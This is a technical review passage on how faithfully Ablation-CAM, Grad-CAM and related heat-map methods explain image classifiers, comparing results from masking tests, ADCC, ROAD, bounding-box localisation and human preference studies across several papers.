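Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, combined three quantities into a single score called ADCC. The first is the average drop. The second, coherency, compares the heat map with a new heat map computed from the masked photograph. It is the correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third, complexity, is in effect the average brightness of the map. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with the average drop and complexity subtracted from 1 so that higher is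 always better. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a drop of 0.25, the score is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{1-0.3} + \frac{1}{1-0.25}} \approx 0.77.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so good results on two of the quantities can't make up for a very poor result on the third.

### Equal numbers of pixels

Desai and Ramaswamy tested Ablation-CAM on ImageNet validation photographs with hard masks that kept the top 20% of pixels. They measured the drop in the class probability and also in the class score. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

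| Network | Head | Probability: Ablation-CAM | Probability: Grad-CAM | Score: Ablation-CAM | Score: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Nonlinear | 41.52 | 45.15 | 29.23 | 34.07 |
| AlexNet | Nonlinear | 76.38 | 80.65 | 58.48 | 66.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Linear | 31.01 | 31.70 | 19.96 | 21.41 |

On Inception-v3, which also has a linear head, the average drops were 23.91% for Ablation-CAM and 24.24% for Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM did better on every network, but its lead was clear only on those with a nonlinear head. Desai and Ramaswamy expected the two methods to perform almost equally on ResNet-50 because it has no hidden fully connected layers.

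Ablation-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 when half the pixels were kept. The probability dropped by 34.45% with Ablation-CAM and 40.28% with Grad-CAM, a wider gap than at the 20% limit.

Unexpectedly, showing AlexNet more of the photograph barely changed Ablation-CAM's drop in probability, which was 76.38% with 20% of the pixels shown, 77.19% with 30% and 76.62% with 50%. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet being a weaker classifier that generalises less well. AlexNet may also react badly to large black areas, in which case much of the drop has little to do with the quality of the map.

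Their supplement also covers Grad-CAM++, a 2018 variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives and emphasises cells with a positive influence on the class. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM in its original paper, but with 20% of the pixels on VGG-16 it did far worse, with a drop in probability of 61.33%. On AlexNet its drop was 78.16%, between those of Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the reversal to mask size. The earlier tests did not fix the number of pixels, so the method that showed more of the photograph did better.

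The results of Poppi and colleagues fit this explanation. They used soft masks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. On VGG-16, the average drop was 32.88% for Grad-CAM++ and 66.42% for Grad-CAM, but the Grad-CAM++ maps were on average 1.7 times as bright as the Grad-CAM maps.

### Soft masks on VGG-16

Jung and Oh compared seven ways of setting the map weights on VGG-16 networks, with 1000 randomly chosen photographs from each of three collections. The last row of the table uses Shapley values estimated from 100 random orders. LIFT-CAM approximates the same values in one backward pass. All figures are percentages:

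| Method | Average drop: ImageNet | Average drop: COCO | Average drop: Pascal VOC | Drop in deletion: ImageNet | Drop in deletion: COCO | Drop in deletion: Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.74 | 30.73 | 30.60 | 25.66 | 17.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 20.87 | 17.20 | 27.98 | 24.16 | 15.85 |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 29.92 | 30.04 | 30.48 | 24.95 | 17.09 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 23.66 | 17.49 | 27.52 | 17.35 | 14.12 |
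| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 23.99 | 25.49 | 32.52 | 26.75 | 19.42 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 18.65 | 17.15 | 32.95 | 26.34 | 20.09 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 27.48 | 18.27 | 16.71 | 33.03 | 27.65 | 20.64 |

Ablation-CAM beats Grad-CAM in all six columns. Compared with Score-CAM, the result depends on the measure. On Pascal VOC, Score-CAM has a much smaller average drop, but Ablation-CAM has a clearly larger drop in deletion. This is to be expected because Score-CAM computes its weights by keeping a region, as the average drop does, while Ablation-CAM removes a map, which is closer to deletion. Reporting only one of the two measures therefore favors one of the methods.

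Jung and Oh point out that soft masks tend to favour maps of large magnitude, so they also computed insertion and deletion curves for ImageNet, which depend only on the order of the pixels. Ablation-CAM had an area of 0.4685 under the insertion curve and 0.0873 under the deletion curve, compared with 0.4427 and 0.0891 for Grad-CAM. LIFT-CAM did slightly better than both, with 0.4712 and 0.0866, while Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on each curve.

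The estimated Shapley values rank first throughout, and the results improve as the number of random orders rises from 1 to 10 to 100. Jung and Oh take this as evidence that map weights should be Shapley values. But on ImageNet, weights from a single random order gave an average drop of 28.16%, lower than both Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM. By the rough estimate given earlier, those weights resemble the Shapley values less than Ablation-CAM's do, so the average drop evidently depends on something besides closeness to the Shapley values.

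### Does the advantage come from saturation?

If the gap is large for nonlinear heads and small for linear ones, internal saturation may be the cause, since saturation can't hide a feature map's contribution in a linear head. Other differences between the two kinds of head could also explain this pattern.

On ResNet-50, measured by class score, Ablation-CAM won on 46.78% of the photographs and Grad-CAM on 36.05%. The rest were ties, presumably mostly photographs for which neither mask lowered the score. Because ResNet-50 has a linear head, this lead can't come from saturation, only from Ablation-CAM's double counting of activation strength. If double counting helps on ResNet-50, it probably also accounts for part of the lead on VGG-16.

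Averaging the slopes could also affect Grad-CAM's results. XGrad-CAM corrects the averaging but leaves any saturation in place. In the table above, it improves on Grad-CAM's average drop for ImageNet by only 0.53 points, about a fifth of the 2.48-point gap between Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

Taken alone, this is evidence for saturation, because better averaging did not close the gap. However, XGrad-CAM also counts each activation only once. A test that isolates saturation would compare Ablation-CAM with a gradient-based method that treats activation strength the same way, such as one that uses XGrad-CAM's estimate of each ablation drop as the map weight. Any remaining difference in the heat maps would come from saturation, explosion or some other change in slope as the activations are removed. None of the comparisons in this section includes such a method. Fu and colleagues found the estimate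 close to the real drops in VGG-16, so the two heat maps would probably look nearly the same.

The AlexNet results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The Ablation-CAM paper suggests that saturation is a by-product of successful training. If so, the gap should be larger for VGG-16, the better classifier, than for AlexNet. But when measured by the class score, the gap is larger for AlexNet whether the masks keep 20%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. When it is measured by probability, which network has the larger gap depends on how many pixels are kept.

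### Conflicting results from 2026

Khadka and colleagues tested eight networks on 2000 ImageNet photographs to evaluate their own method, DD-CAM, which keeps a small set of maps that preserves the prediction. Their table gives averages for three groups of networks. The drops and complexity are percentages here:

| Networks | Method | Average drop | Drop in deletion | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
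| Nonlinear head | Grad-CAM | 19.13 | 51.20 | 25.67 | 0.7437 |
| Nonlinear head | Ablation-CAM | 24.13 | 53.97 | 22.53 | 0.7507 |
| Nonlinear head | DD-CAM | 16.10 | 54.23 | 21.70 | 0.7873 |
| Linear head | Grad-CAM | 15.30 | 38.23 | 25.17 | 0.8010 |
| Linear head | Ablation-CAM | 19.20 | 36.27 | 21.97 | 0.7803 |
| Linear head | DD-CAM | 13.93 | 38.73 | 21.37 | 0.8087 |
| Vision transformers | Grad-CAM | 78.51 | 11.47 | 23.03 | 0.1721 |
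| Vision transformers | Ablation-CAM | 56.15 | 10.62 | 16.18 | 0.4389 |
| Vision transformers | Score-CAM | 15.29 | 20.28 | 28.83 | 0.8103 |

On the VGG networks, Ablation-CAM now has a larger average drop than Grad-CAM, the opposite of what both earlier studies found. Its drop in deletion is still better than Grad-CAM's.

Ablation-CAM's maps are about 12% dimmer on average, which fits the method's double counting of activation strength. This may be part of the explanation, because a dimmer soft mask shows the network less of the photograph and so increases the average drop. In the deletion test, a dimmer map removes less of the photograph, which should have made the drop smaller. Yet on the VGG networks, Ablation-CAM caused a larger drop than Grad-CAM despite removing less, which is good evidence that its brightest regions matter more to these networks.

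For linear heads, the maps are dimmer by a similar amount and Ablation-CAM does worse on both measures, which is expected if brightness is the main difference. Only nonlinear heads give Ablation-CAM an advantage in deletion, so the 2020 pattern holds in one column of the table.

The transformer results are harder to interpret. Ablation-CAM's ADCC is much better than Grad-CAM's but far below Score-CAM's. Its drop in deletion is slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. These results may also not apply to the published version of Ablation-CAM, because pytorch-grad-cam does not use zeros to ablate transformer channels.

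*Learn to Rank* (2026) also reports a poor average drop for Grad-CAM, 84.33% on ViT-B/16. But a method can have a poor average drop and still rank the regions of a photograph fairly well. With the same maps, the area under the network's accuracy curve was 0.33 when the test removed the highest-ranked regions first, compared with 0.58 when it removed the lowest-ranked regions first.

### Removing the top 5%

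Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran a deletion test with a small hard mask. They removed the top 5% of pixels from correctly classified photographs and recorded the fall in class probability, as a plain difference and not a percentage of the original. Larger is better:

| Network | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1354 | 0.1328 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1339 | 0.1360 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.1140 | 0.1131 |
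| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.1696 | 0.1919 |

The first three rows show no real difference between the two methods. Results vary from photograph to photograph with standard deviations of about 0.25, so with at most 1000 photographs, each average has a standard error of about 0.008 or more. That is at least three times the differences in these rows. Comparing the two methods photograph by photograph would be more precise, but Williamson and colleagues compared each method this way only with their own, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM.

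On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, Ablation-CAM is behind by 0.022. Its feature maps can contain negative values, which complicate ablation.

A 5% mask also does a poor job of distinguishing these methods. It covers the area of about two and a half cells on a 7×7 grid and about ten on a 14×14 grid. Two methods that agree on the brightest spot therefore get nearly the same result, even if one leaves a second important region black. Saturation and redundancy cause this kind of error, so the near-tie on VGG-19 is weak evidence about either problem.

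### One method, four different numbers

The studies disagree about Grad-CAM itself before they disagree about Ablation-CAM:

| Study | ImageNet photographs | Mask | Average drop for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | All 50,000 | Soft | 66.42% |
| Desai and Ramaswamy | Validation set | Top 20% of pixels | 45.15% |
| Jung and Oh | 1000 | Soft | 31.89% |
| Khadka and colleagues | 2000 | Presumably soft | 19.13% (average with VGG-11 and VGG-19) |

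Chance in choosing the photographs can't explain this. The drop for one photograph lies between 0% and 100%, so its standard deviation is at most 50 points, and the average drop over 1000 random photographs has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. The first and third rows differ by more than 34 points, although both studies used soft masks on the same network architecture.

Software details are the more likely cause. The software subtracts the average colour of the training images from each photograph before the network receives it. Masking before this subtraction makes hidden pixels black, while masking afterwards gives them the average colour, which disturbs most networks less. The choice of layer also matters, because "the last convolutional layer" of VGG-16 can mean either the last convolution or the ReLU that follows it, and the maps contain negative values only before the ReLU.

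This last choice could also explain why Ablation-CAM loses to Grad-CAM in one study and wins in another. Attaching pytorch-grad-cam to the convolution instead of the ReLU would make the library use its very negative replacement values. This would completely change Ablation-CAM's weights but not affect Grad-CAM, which doesn't use those values. We can only guess whether this happened in the tests by Khadka and colleagues, but rerunning Ablation-CAM on VGG-16 at both points would show how much the choice matters.

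Insertion and deletion curves avoid only some of these problems. On VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues found an insertion area of 36.60% for Grad-CAM++ and 19.56% for Grad-CAM, whereas Jung and Oh found Grad-CAM slightly ahead, with 44.27% to Grad-CAM++'s 43.50%. The size of the maps doesn't affect this measure, so it can't fully explain why Grad-CAM++ did so well in the first study.

Even ADCC is not calculated in a uniform way. The VGG-16 figures of Poppi and colleagues follow from putting the averages of the three components into the formula. Doing the same with the averages of Khadka and colleagues for nonlinear heads gives 0.824 for Ablation-CAM and for Grad-CAM alike, but their table has 0.751 and 0.744. They may have calculated the score for each photograph first, which can only lower the average. (That doesn't explain Score-CAM's 0.810 on transformers, which is slightly above the 0.802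 that its own components allow.)

In their review, Eshghi and colleagues describe evaluation in the field as fragmented and avoid combining results from incompatible tests. For Ablation-CAM, only comparisons within a single study are strong evidence.

### Maps that score well without explaining anything

A test of faithfulness should at least reject a map that ignores the network. Poppi and colleagues built such a map, called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for one corner pixel, where it is 0. Used as a soft mask, it leaves the photograph almost unchanged, so its average drop on VGG-16 is 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods they tested. Fake-CAM also raises the probability for 45.51% of the photographs, nearly twice as many as Score-CAM. It fails on ADCC, which penalizes complexity, because its complexity is 100%.

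Domeniconi and colleagues got past ADCC too, with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is 50%, and its coherency is perfect because the method draws the same map for every image. The masked photograph is just the original at half brightness. Networks can tolerate this well, as the brightness experiment with GoogLeNet showed. If the drop were zero, ADCC would be

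$$\frac{3}{1 + \frac{1}{1-0.5} + 1} = 0.75.$$

In practice the drop is somewhat above zero and the score somewhat lower, but 0.75 is close to the scores Khadka and colleagues report for Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM on the VGG networks. Since a uniform grey map can score close to both methods, the 0.007 difference between them is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

The other common objection is that a masked photograph is unlike anything in the training set. If the probability falls when a test blacks out a region, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be responding to the black patch and its outline. Choosing what to put in place of the masked pixels raises the same problem as choosing a replacement for a feature map.

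*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) measured how much the replacement for hidden patches matters, using breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and an attention-based method were the top two in the deletion test under every replacement, but their order depended on the replacement. The study then adopted attention masking, which keeps the network from attending to the hidden patches. Attention masking requires a transformer, so it doesn't work for the tests on VGG-16.

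### ROAD and images with a known answer

For convolutional networks, ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings and adds some noise, rather than blacking them out, so the mask leaves no sharp outline. It removes the most important pixels first in one series of images and the least important first in another, then averages the difference in probability between the two.

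Suppose the test removes the least important 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in the boxer photograph, and the resulting probabilities are 0.78, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.50. When it removes the same percentages of the most important pixels instead, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The differences are 0.38, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.45, and the ROAD score is their average, 0.495. Both series remove the same number of pixels at each step, so if altering the image were enough to lower the probability, both would fall and much of the effect would cancel.

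In tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, ROAD correctly gave trivial maps low scores. However, ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking would get the same score even if one showed a region as faint and the other showed it as almost fully bright. The researchers therefore proposed ARCC, which replaces the average drop in ADCC with ROAD.

To find out which measure to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues trained networks on images where they knew which part determined the class. Each image shows one of six geometric shapes on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same selection of backgrounds, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the networks must be using the shapes. The researchers then compared ten explanation methods and checked how closely each measure followed the similarity between the heat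 maps and the true shapes. ARCC followed it best. The average drop did worst, both here and on FunnyBirds, a second artificial dataset, where the test removes parts of birds.

This result undermines the most widely used measure in the comparisons above, but it has two weak points. First, the true map marks the whole shape, although a network might need only a corner to recognise a triangle. Second, the paper's formula for the average drop divides by the probability of the masked image instead of the original. In the boxer example, that would turn 25% into 33%, and if the masked image had a probability of 0.01, the drop would be 7900%. If the software used the formula as printed, a few extreme values could have weakened the correlation.

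Ablation-CAM was not among the ten methods, and none of the comparisons between Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM described here used ROAD. The closest alternatives are the tests with equal numbers of pixels. In the two larger ones, by Desai and Ramaswamy and by Jung and Oh, Ablation-CAM leads on VGG-16, but both tests fill the hidden area with a constant.

### Randomising the network

The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues alter the network instead of masking the photograph. Wang and colleagues later compared heat maps from a trained network with those from an untrained one and reported that Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ all pass this test. Neither study covers Ablation-CAM, which appeared after the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

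Judging by its formula, Ablation-CAM should pass the test of replacing the model's weights with random numbers. Randomising the head's weights changes how far the class score falls when a feature map is removed, which changes the map weights. The heat map may still somewhat resemble the original as long as the convolutional layers are intact, because the feature maps are the same and the formula favours strongly active ones regardless of how the head uses them. Randomising the convolutional layers as well would remove that resemblance.

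*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, and the toy network with two redundant copies shows why. Ablation-CAM leaves its top row black. If the head's weights were randomized, the copies would probably no longer compensate for each other, so the top row would get some nonzero weight and the heat map would change. Ablation-CAM would then pass the test even though its original heat map missed the network's main evidence.

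## Localisation, class discrimination and human trust

An unfaithful heat map can cover the object better than a faithful one. If a network learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a faithful map for "boat" would highlight the water instead of the boat. A map that marked whatever stood out most in the image, regardless of what the network used, would cover the boat almost perfectly.

Localisation is how well a map covers the object. Class discrimination is how well it highlights only the class in question, so a map for "person" should not light up the bottle next to the person. People may also trust a map that does neither well. *MetaCAM* (2023) points out that researchers have judged CAM methods by localisation, class discrimination, human trust and masking tests, which makes a single ranking infeasible.

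Selvaraju and colleagues reported a real case similar to the boat example. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps were useful because they revealed that the network was not using the features one would hope for, such as a stethoscope. A localisation test based on a box around the whole person would have counted these maps as correct.

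### Heat maps and bounding boxes

Jung and Oh measured how much of a heat map's brightness falls inside the box that annotators drew around the object. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, added up its values inside the box and divided by the total for the whole photograph. The figures are averages over 1000 random ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 as the network:

| Method | Brightness inside the box |
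|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.76% |
| XGrad-CAM | 47.91% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.14% |
| Score-CAM | 51.14% |
| Ablation-CAM | 51.87% |
| LIFT-CAM | 52.43% |

A uniform heat map would score the share of the image that the bounding box covers. Many ImageNet objects fill much of the picture, so even such a map can score well. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

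Ablation-CAM leads Grad-CAM by about four points, but XGrad-CAM's result suggests that saturation is not the reason. Fu and colleagues found that XGrad-CAM closely estimates the ablation drops in VGG-16, so the slope form of Ablation-CAM should produce much the same heat maps and score about 48%. The published form differs from the slope form only in counting activation strength twice.

Double counting activation strength can raise the score by itself. Suppose one feature map highlights the object with a brightness of 1 and another highlights an equal area of background with a brightness of 0.5, so two thirds of the brightness is in the box. If the difference comes entirely from activation strength, counting it twice lowers the background to 0.25 and raises the share in the box to 80%.

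Khadka and colleagues ran a harder test on 1000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormal area. Overlap is the area that the box and the highlighted region share, divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of the highlighted region inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that the map highlights.

| Method | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
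|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |

Recall divided by precision gives the size of the highlighted region relative to the box. Calculated from these averages, this ratio is between 2.2 and 2.4 for all four methods. DD-CAM therefore seems to do better because it highlights a different part of the X-ray, not a larger or smaller one.

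The network in this test, DenseNet-121, has a linear head, so the near-tie between Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM is not evidence for or against saturation.

The linear head also makes the low overlap puzzling. If the maps come from directly before the averaging, Grad-CAM shows exactly how much positive evidence each cell adds to the score. An overlap of 0.060 would then suggest that the network found most of its evidence outside the radiologists' boxes. This is possible, since Williamson and colleagues mention medical networks that relied on text in the image or on position instead of the disease. In that case, DD-CAM would be better at finding the abnormality without being more faithful. But the maps may instead have come from the last convolution, which is followed by a normalisation and a ReLU, so Grad-CAM's division of the score would no longer be exact.

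Tests with boxes all rest on the assumption that the network uses only what is inside the box, although networks are known to use context as well (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*).

Their own test, DiFull, removes the doubt by arranging four photographs in a 2×2 grid, sending each through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classification head. The score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any brightness on them in its heat map is certainly wrong. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, to detect methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

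In one of their examples, Grad-CAM is used to explain a butterfly at the top left, but it also highlights another at the bottom right. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a map that responds to butterfly wings brightens both butterflies. Ablation-CAM also uses one weight per map and would make the same mistake. This suggests that the Pascal VOC heat maps that spread from one object to another could have the same cause, without any gradient saturation.

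Rao and colleagues also compared methods at the same layer, because explaining only the last part of a network is easier than explaining all of it. Some apparent differences between methods then practically vanished.

### Telling two classes apart

Desai and Ramaswamy tested class discrimination by showing ten people visualisations for 50 image-category pairs, taken from Pascal VOC photographs with two kinds of object. They asked which of the two categories each visualisation showed. The answers were correct 73.6% of the time with Guided Ablation-CAM and 65.4% with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

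If all ten people judged every pair, Ablation-CAM received 368 correct answers out of 500, against 327. If the answers were all independent, the gap of 8.2 points would have a standard error of about 3 points. But people looking at the same picture tend to make the same mistake. If they always agreed, the effective sample size would be only 50 pairs, and the standard error would be about 9 points. The actual standard error lies between these two values, so the result favours Ablation-CAM but is not conclusive.

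The test follows an earlier one by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which 43 online workers judged 90 pairs. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guided Grad-CAM's score differs by about four points between the two studies, which is half the gap between it and Guided Ablation-CAM.

People can name the category only if the visualisation looks like the object. A network that recognised trains by the rails would do badly on this test even if its map were perfectly faithful.

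Williamson and colleagues avoid human judges. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's top class and another for its second choice, and measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps share. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. CASE, their own method, removes from the gradient whatever the class has in common with the classes that the network most often confuses with it. The results for ImageNet were:

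| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Ablation-CAM fails clearly in all four cases, with a p-value of 1 each time. In this one-sided test, that means the overlap was mostly above 50%.

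Ablation-CAM's only success, at DenseNet's last convolution, is less impressive than it looks. Williamson and colleagues attribute the success to sparse activity in that layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. But the layer has only 32 channels, which join the output of earlier layers to make 1920 feature maps, so a heat map made there shows the contribution of only those 32. Ablation-CAM fails at the final normalisation, where all 1920 maps are present.

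Some of the overlap is legitimate. A network's top two classes are often similar. If they are two breeds of terrier, for example, the dog's head is evidence for both, so maps that explain each class score separately should both highlight it. CASE instead highlights what supports one class over its rivals, and this test gives higher scores to maps that do so.

Ablation-CAM also has its own fault here. It double-counts activation, so it favours strongly active maps whatever the class. For example, a linear head might take two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid with one active cell. The activations are 12 and 8, so the maps average 3 and 2. The weights for the two maps are 1 and 0.5 for class A, and 0.5 and 1 for class B.

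| Class | Active cell | Adds to the score | Grad-CAM, rescaled | Ablation-CAM, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Map 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Map 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| B | Map 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | Map 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |

Map 2 contributes more than map 1 to class B, and Grad-CAM's brightest cell moves accordingly, while Ablation-CAM's stays where it was. The test above uses only the brightest pixels, so it would not distinguish between the two Ablation-CAM maps.

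An easier test compares the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. *There and Back Again* (2020) does this for VGG-16 and reports that Grad-CAM's two maps are anti-correlated, so places that count for one class tend to count against the other. The published Ablation-CAM formula might fail even this test. The lowest class usually has a negative score, so dividing by it would reverse the map and highlight the evidence against that class, which is probably the same object that supports the top class.

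Dividing by the class score is also a problem for classes that are absent from the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a network's five most probable classes and counted a hit if the brightest point lay on an object of that class. If the class was absent, they also counted a hit when the map stayed below a brightness threshold. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for an older method.

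This only works before rescaling, since every rescaled map peaks at 1. With Ablation-CAM, the threshold would mean little even before rescaling, because each weight is the drop in score as a fraction of the original score. If removing a map lowers the score from 10 to 8, the map's weight is 0.2, the same as if the score fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The evidence is twenty times weaker in the second case, but equally active maps would look equally bright.

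### Which maps people prefer

In another study by Desai and Ramaswamy, ten people compared Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images. On average, they preferred Ablation-CAM for 130.8 images and Grad-CAM for 62.8, and judged the two the same for 56.4. Excluding ties, they preferred Ablation-CAM in about 68% of the comparisons.

A margin that large is unlikely to come from the choice of individual images, though ten people are too few to show how widely others share the preference. The bigger limitation is that they were asked where the object is, so the study measures localisation by eye. People can answer that question without knowing anything about the network, and they would probably prefer a neat map of the boat even if the network had relied on the water. The result agrees with Ablation-CAM's higher share of brightness inside ImageNet boxes, but it is not separate evidence of faithfulness.

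The images also came from only five classes, chosen because the network classifies them accurately. People need explanations most when a network is wrong or relies on something odd, and such cases should be rare in these classes.

Desai and Ramaswamy then tested whether the maps help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on Pascal VOC, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. People saw a visualisation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 means that VGG-16 is clearly more reliable. The mean rating with Ablation-CAM was 1.31. When Selvaraju and colleagues ran this test with 54 online workers, the mean for Guided Grad-CAM was 1.27. Because the two studies used separate groups of people, the difference of 0.04 is not evidence that either method is better.

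The earlier study also tested guided backpropagation alone, which received a mean rating of 1.00. People recognised VGG-16 as the better network from a method that largely ignores what a network has learned, as randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues showed. They may simply have preferred the sharper picture. VGG-16's visualisations show finer detail because its first-layer filters are 3 pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, while AlexNet's are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time. Both networks had classified all the images in that study correctly, so the ratings don't show whether a map would help people notice a mistake.

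However, there is some evidence that visual explanations can increase people's trust in a model even when it is wrong. Williamson and colleagues cite this finding from HIVE, a 2021 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues.

### The dog that the network no longer recognises

In the altered photograph mentioned earlier, VGG-16's probability for "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%, yet the Ablation-CAM map still located the dog. Desai and Ramaswamy present this as robustness. Grad-CAM has the same property. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat until VGG-16's probability for "airliner" exceeded 0.9999. The probability for "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, and the Grad-CAM map still located the dog.

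If the network has changed its mind and the map has not, one may suspect that the map doesn't follow the decision. But the map explains the score for "boxer", and that score need not have fallen much. The odds of "boxer" dropped from 0.42/0.58 to 0.0002/0.9998, a factor of about 3600. A rival class can cause all of this by gaining enough points, without any change in the boxer's own score:

$$\ln 3600 \approx 8.2.$$

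More precisely, the logarithm of the other classes' summed exponentials must rise by 8.2. In that case the map correctly stays on the dog, because the evidence for "boxer" is still there, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted another class.

The boxer's score may instead have collapsed, which rescaling would hide. The same map could therefore result from very different events inside the network, but someone who saw only the map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog.

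*Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) describes similar behaviour in ordinary photographs. CAM maps for the action "texting message" highlighted a person's hands whether or not the person was texting. Such a map shows which part of the image looks most like the class, even if the network does not predict that class.

One could find out what the alteration did by comparing the boxer's score before and after it, then making a map for the class the network now prefers. If that map also covered the dog, one could learn little about either class from the location alone. A more direct check would be to remove each feature map and measure the change in the new class's lead over "boxer". One picture and two boxer maps are not enough to choose between these possibilities.

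Other studies of altered images don't settle the question. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) argues that if an explanation is reliable, alterations that fool the network should mainly change the regions the explanation highlights, and finds no such relationship for Grad-CAM. However, an attack can spread tiny changes over the whole image. A single cell in VGG-16's last feature maps depends on most of the image, so changes outside the bright region can still affect the activations inside it.

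Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, report that Grad-CAM was not robust: the regions it highlighted shifted consistently in all five networks they attacked, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A shift is desirable if the map explains the network's new prediction, since the reasons for that prediction should differ from those for the old one. If the map explains the original class, it should shift only as far as the evidence for that class has moved.
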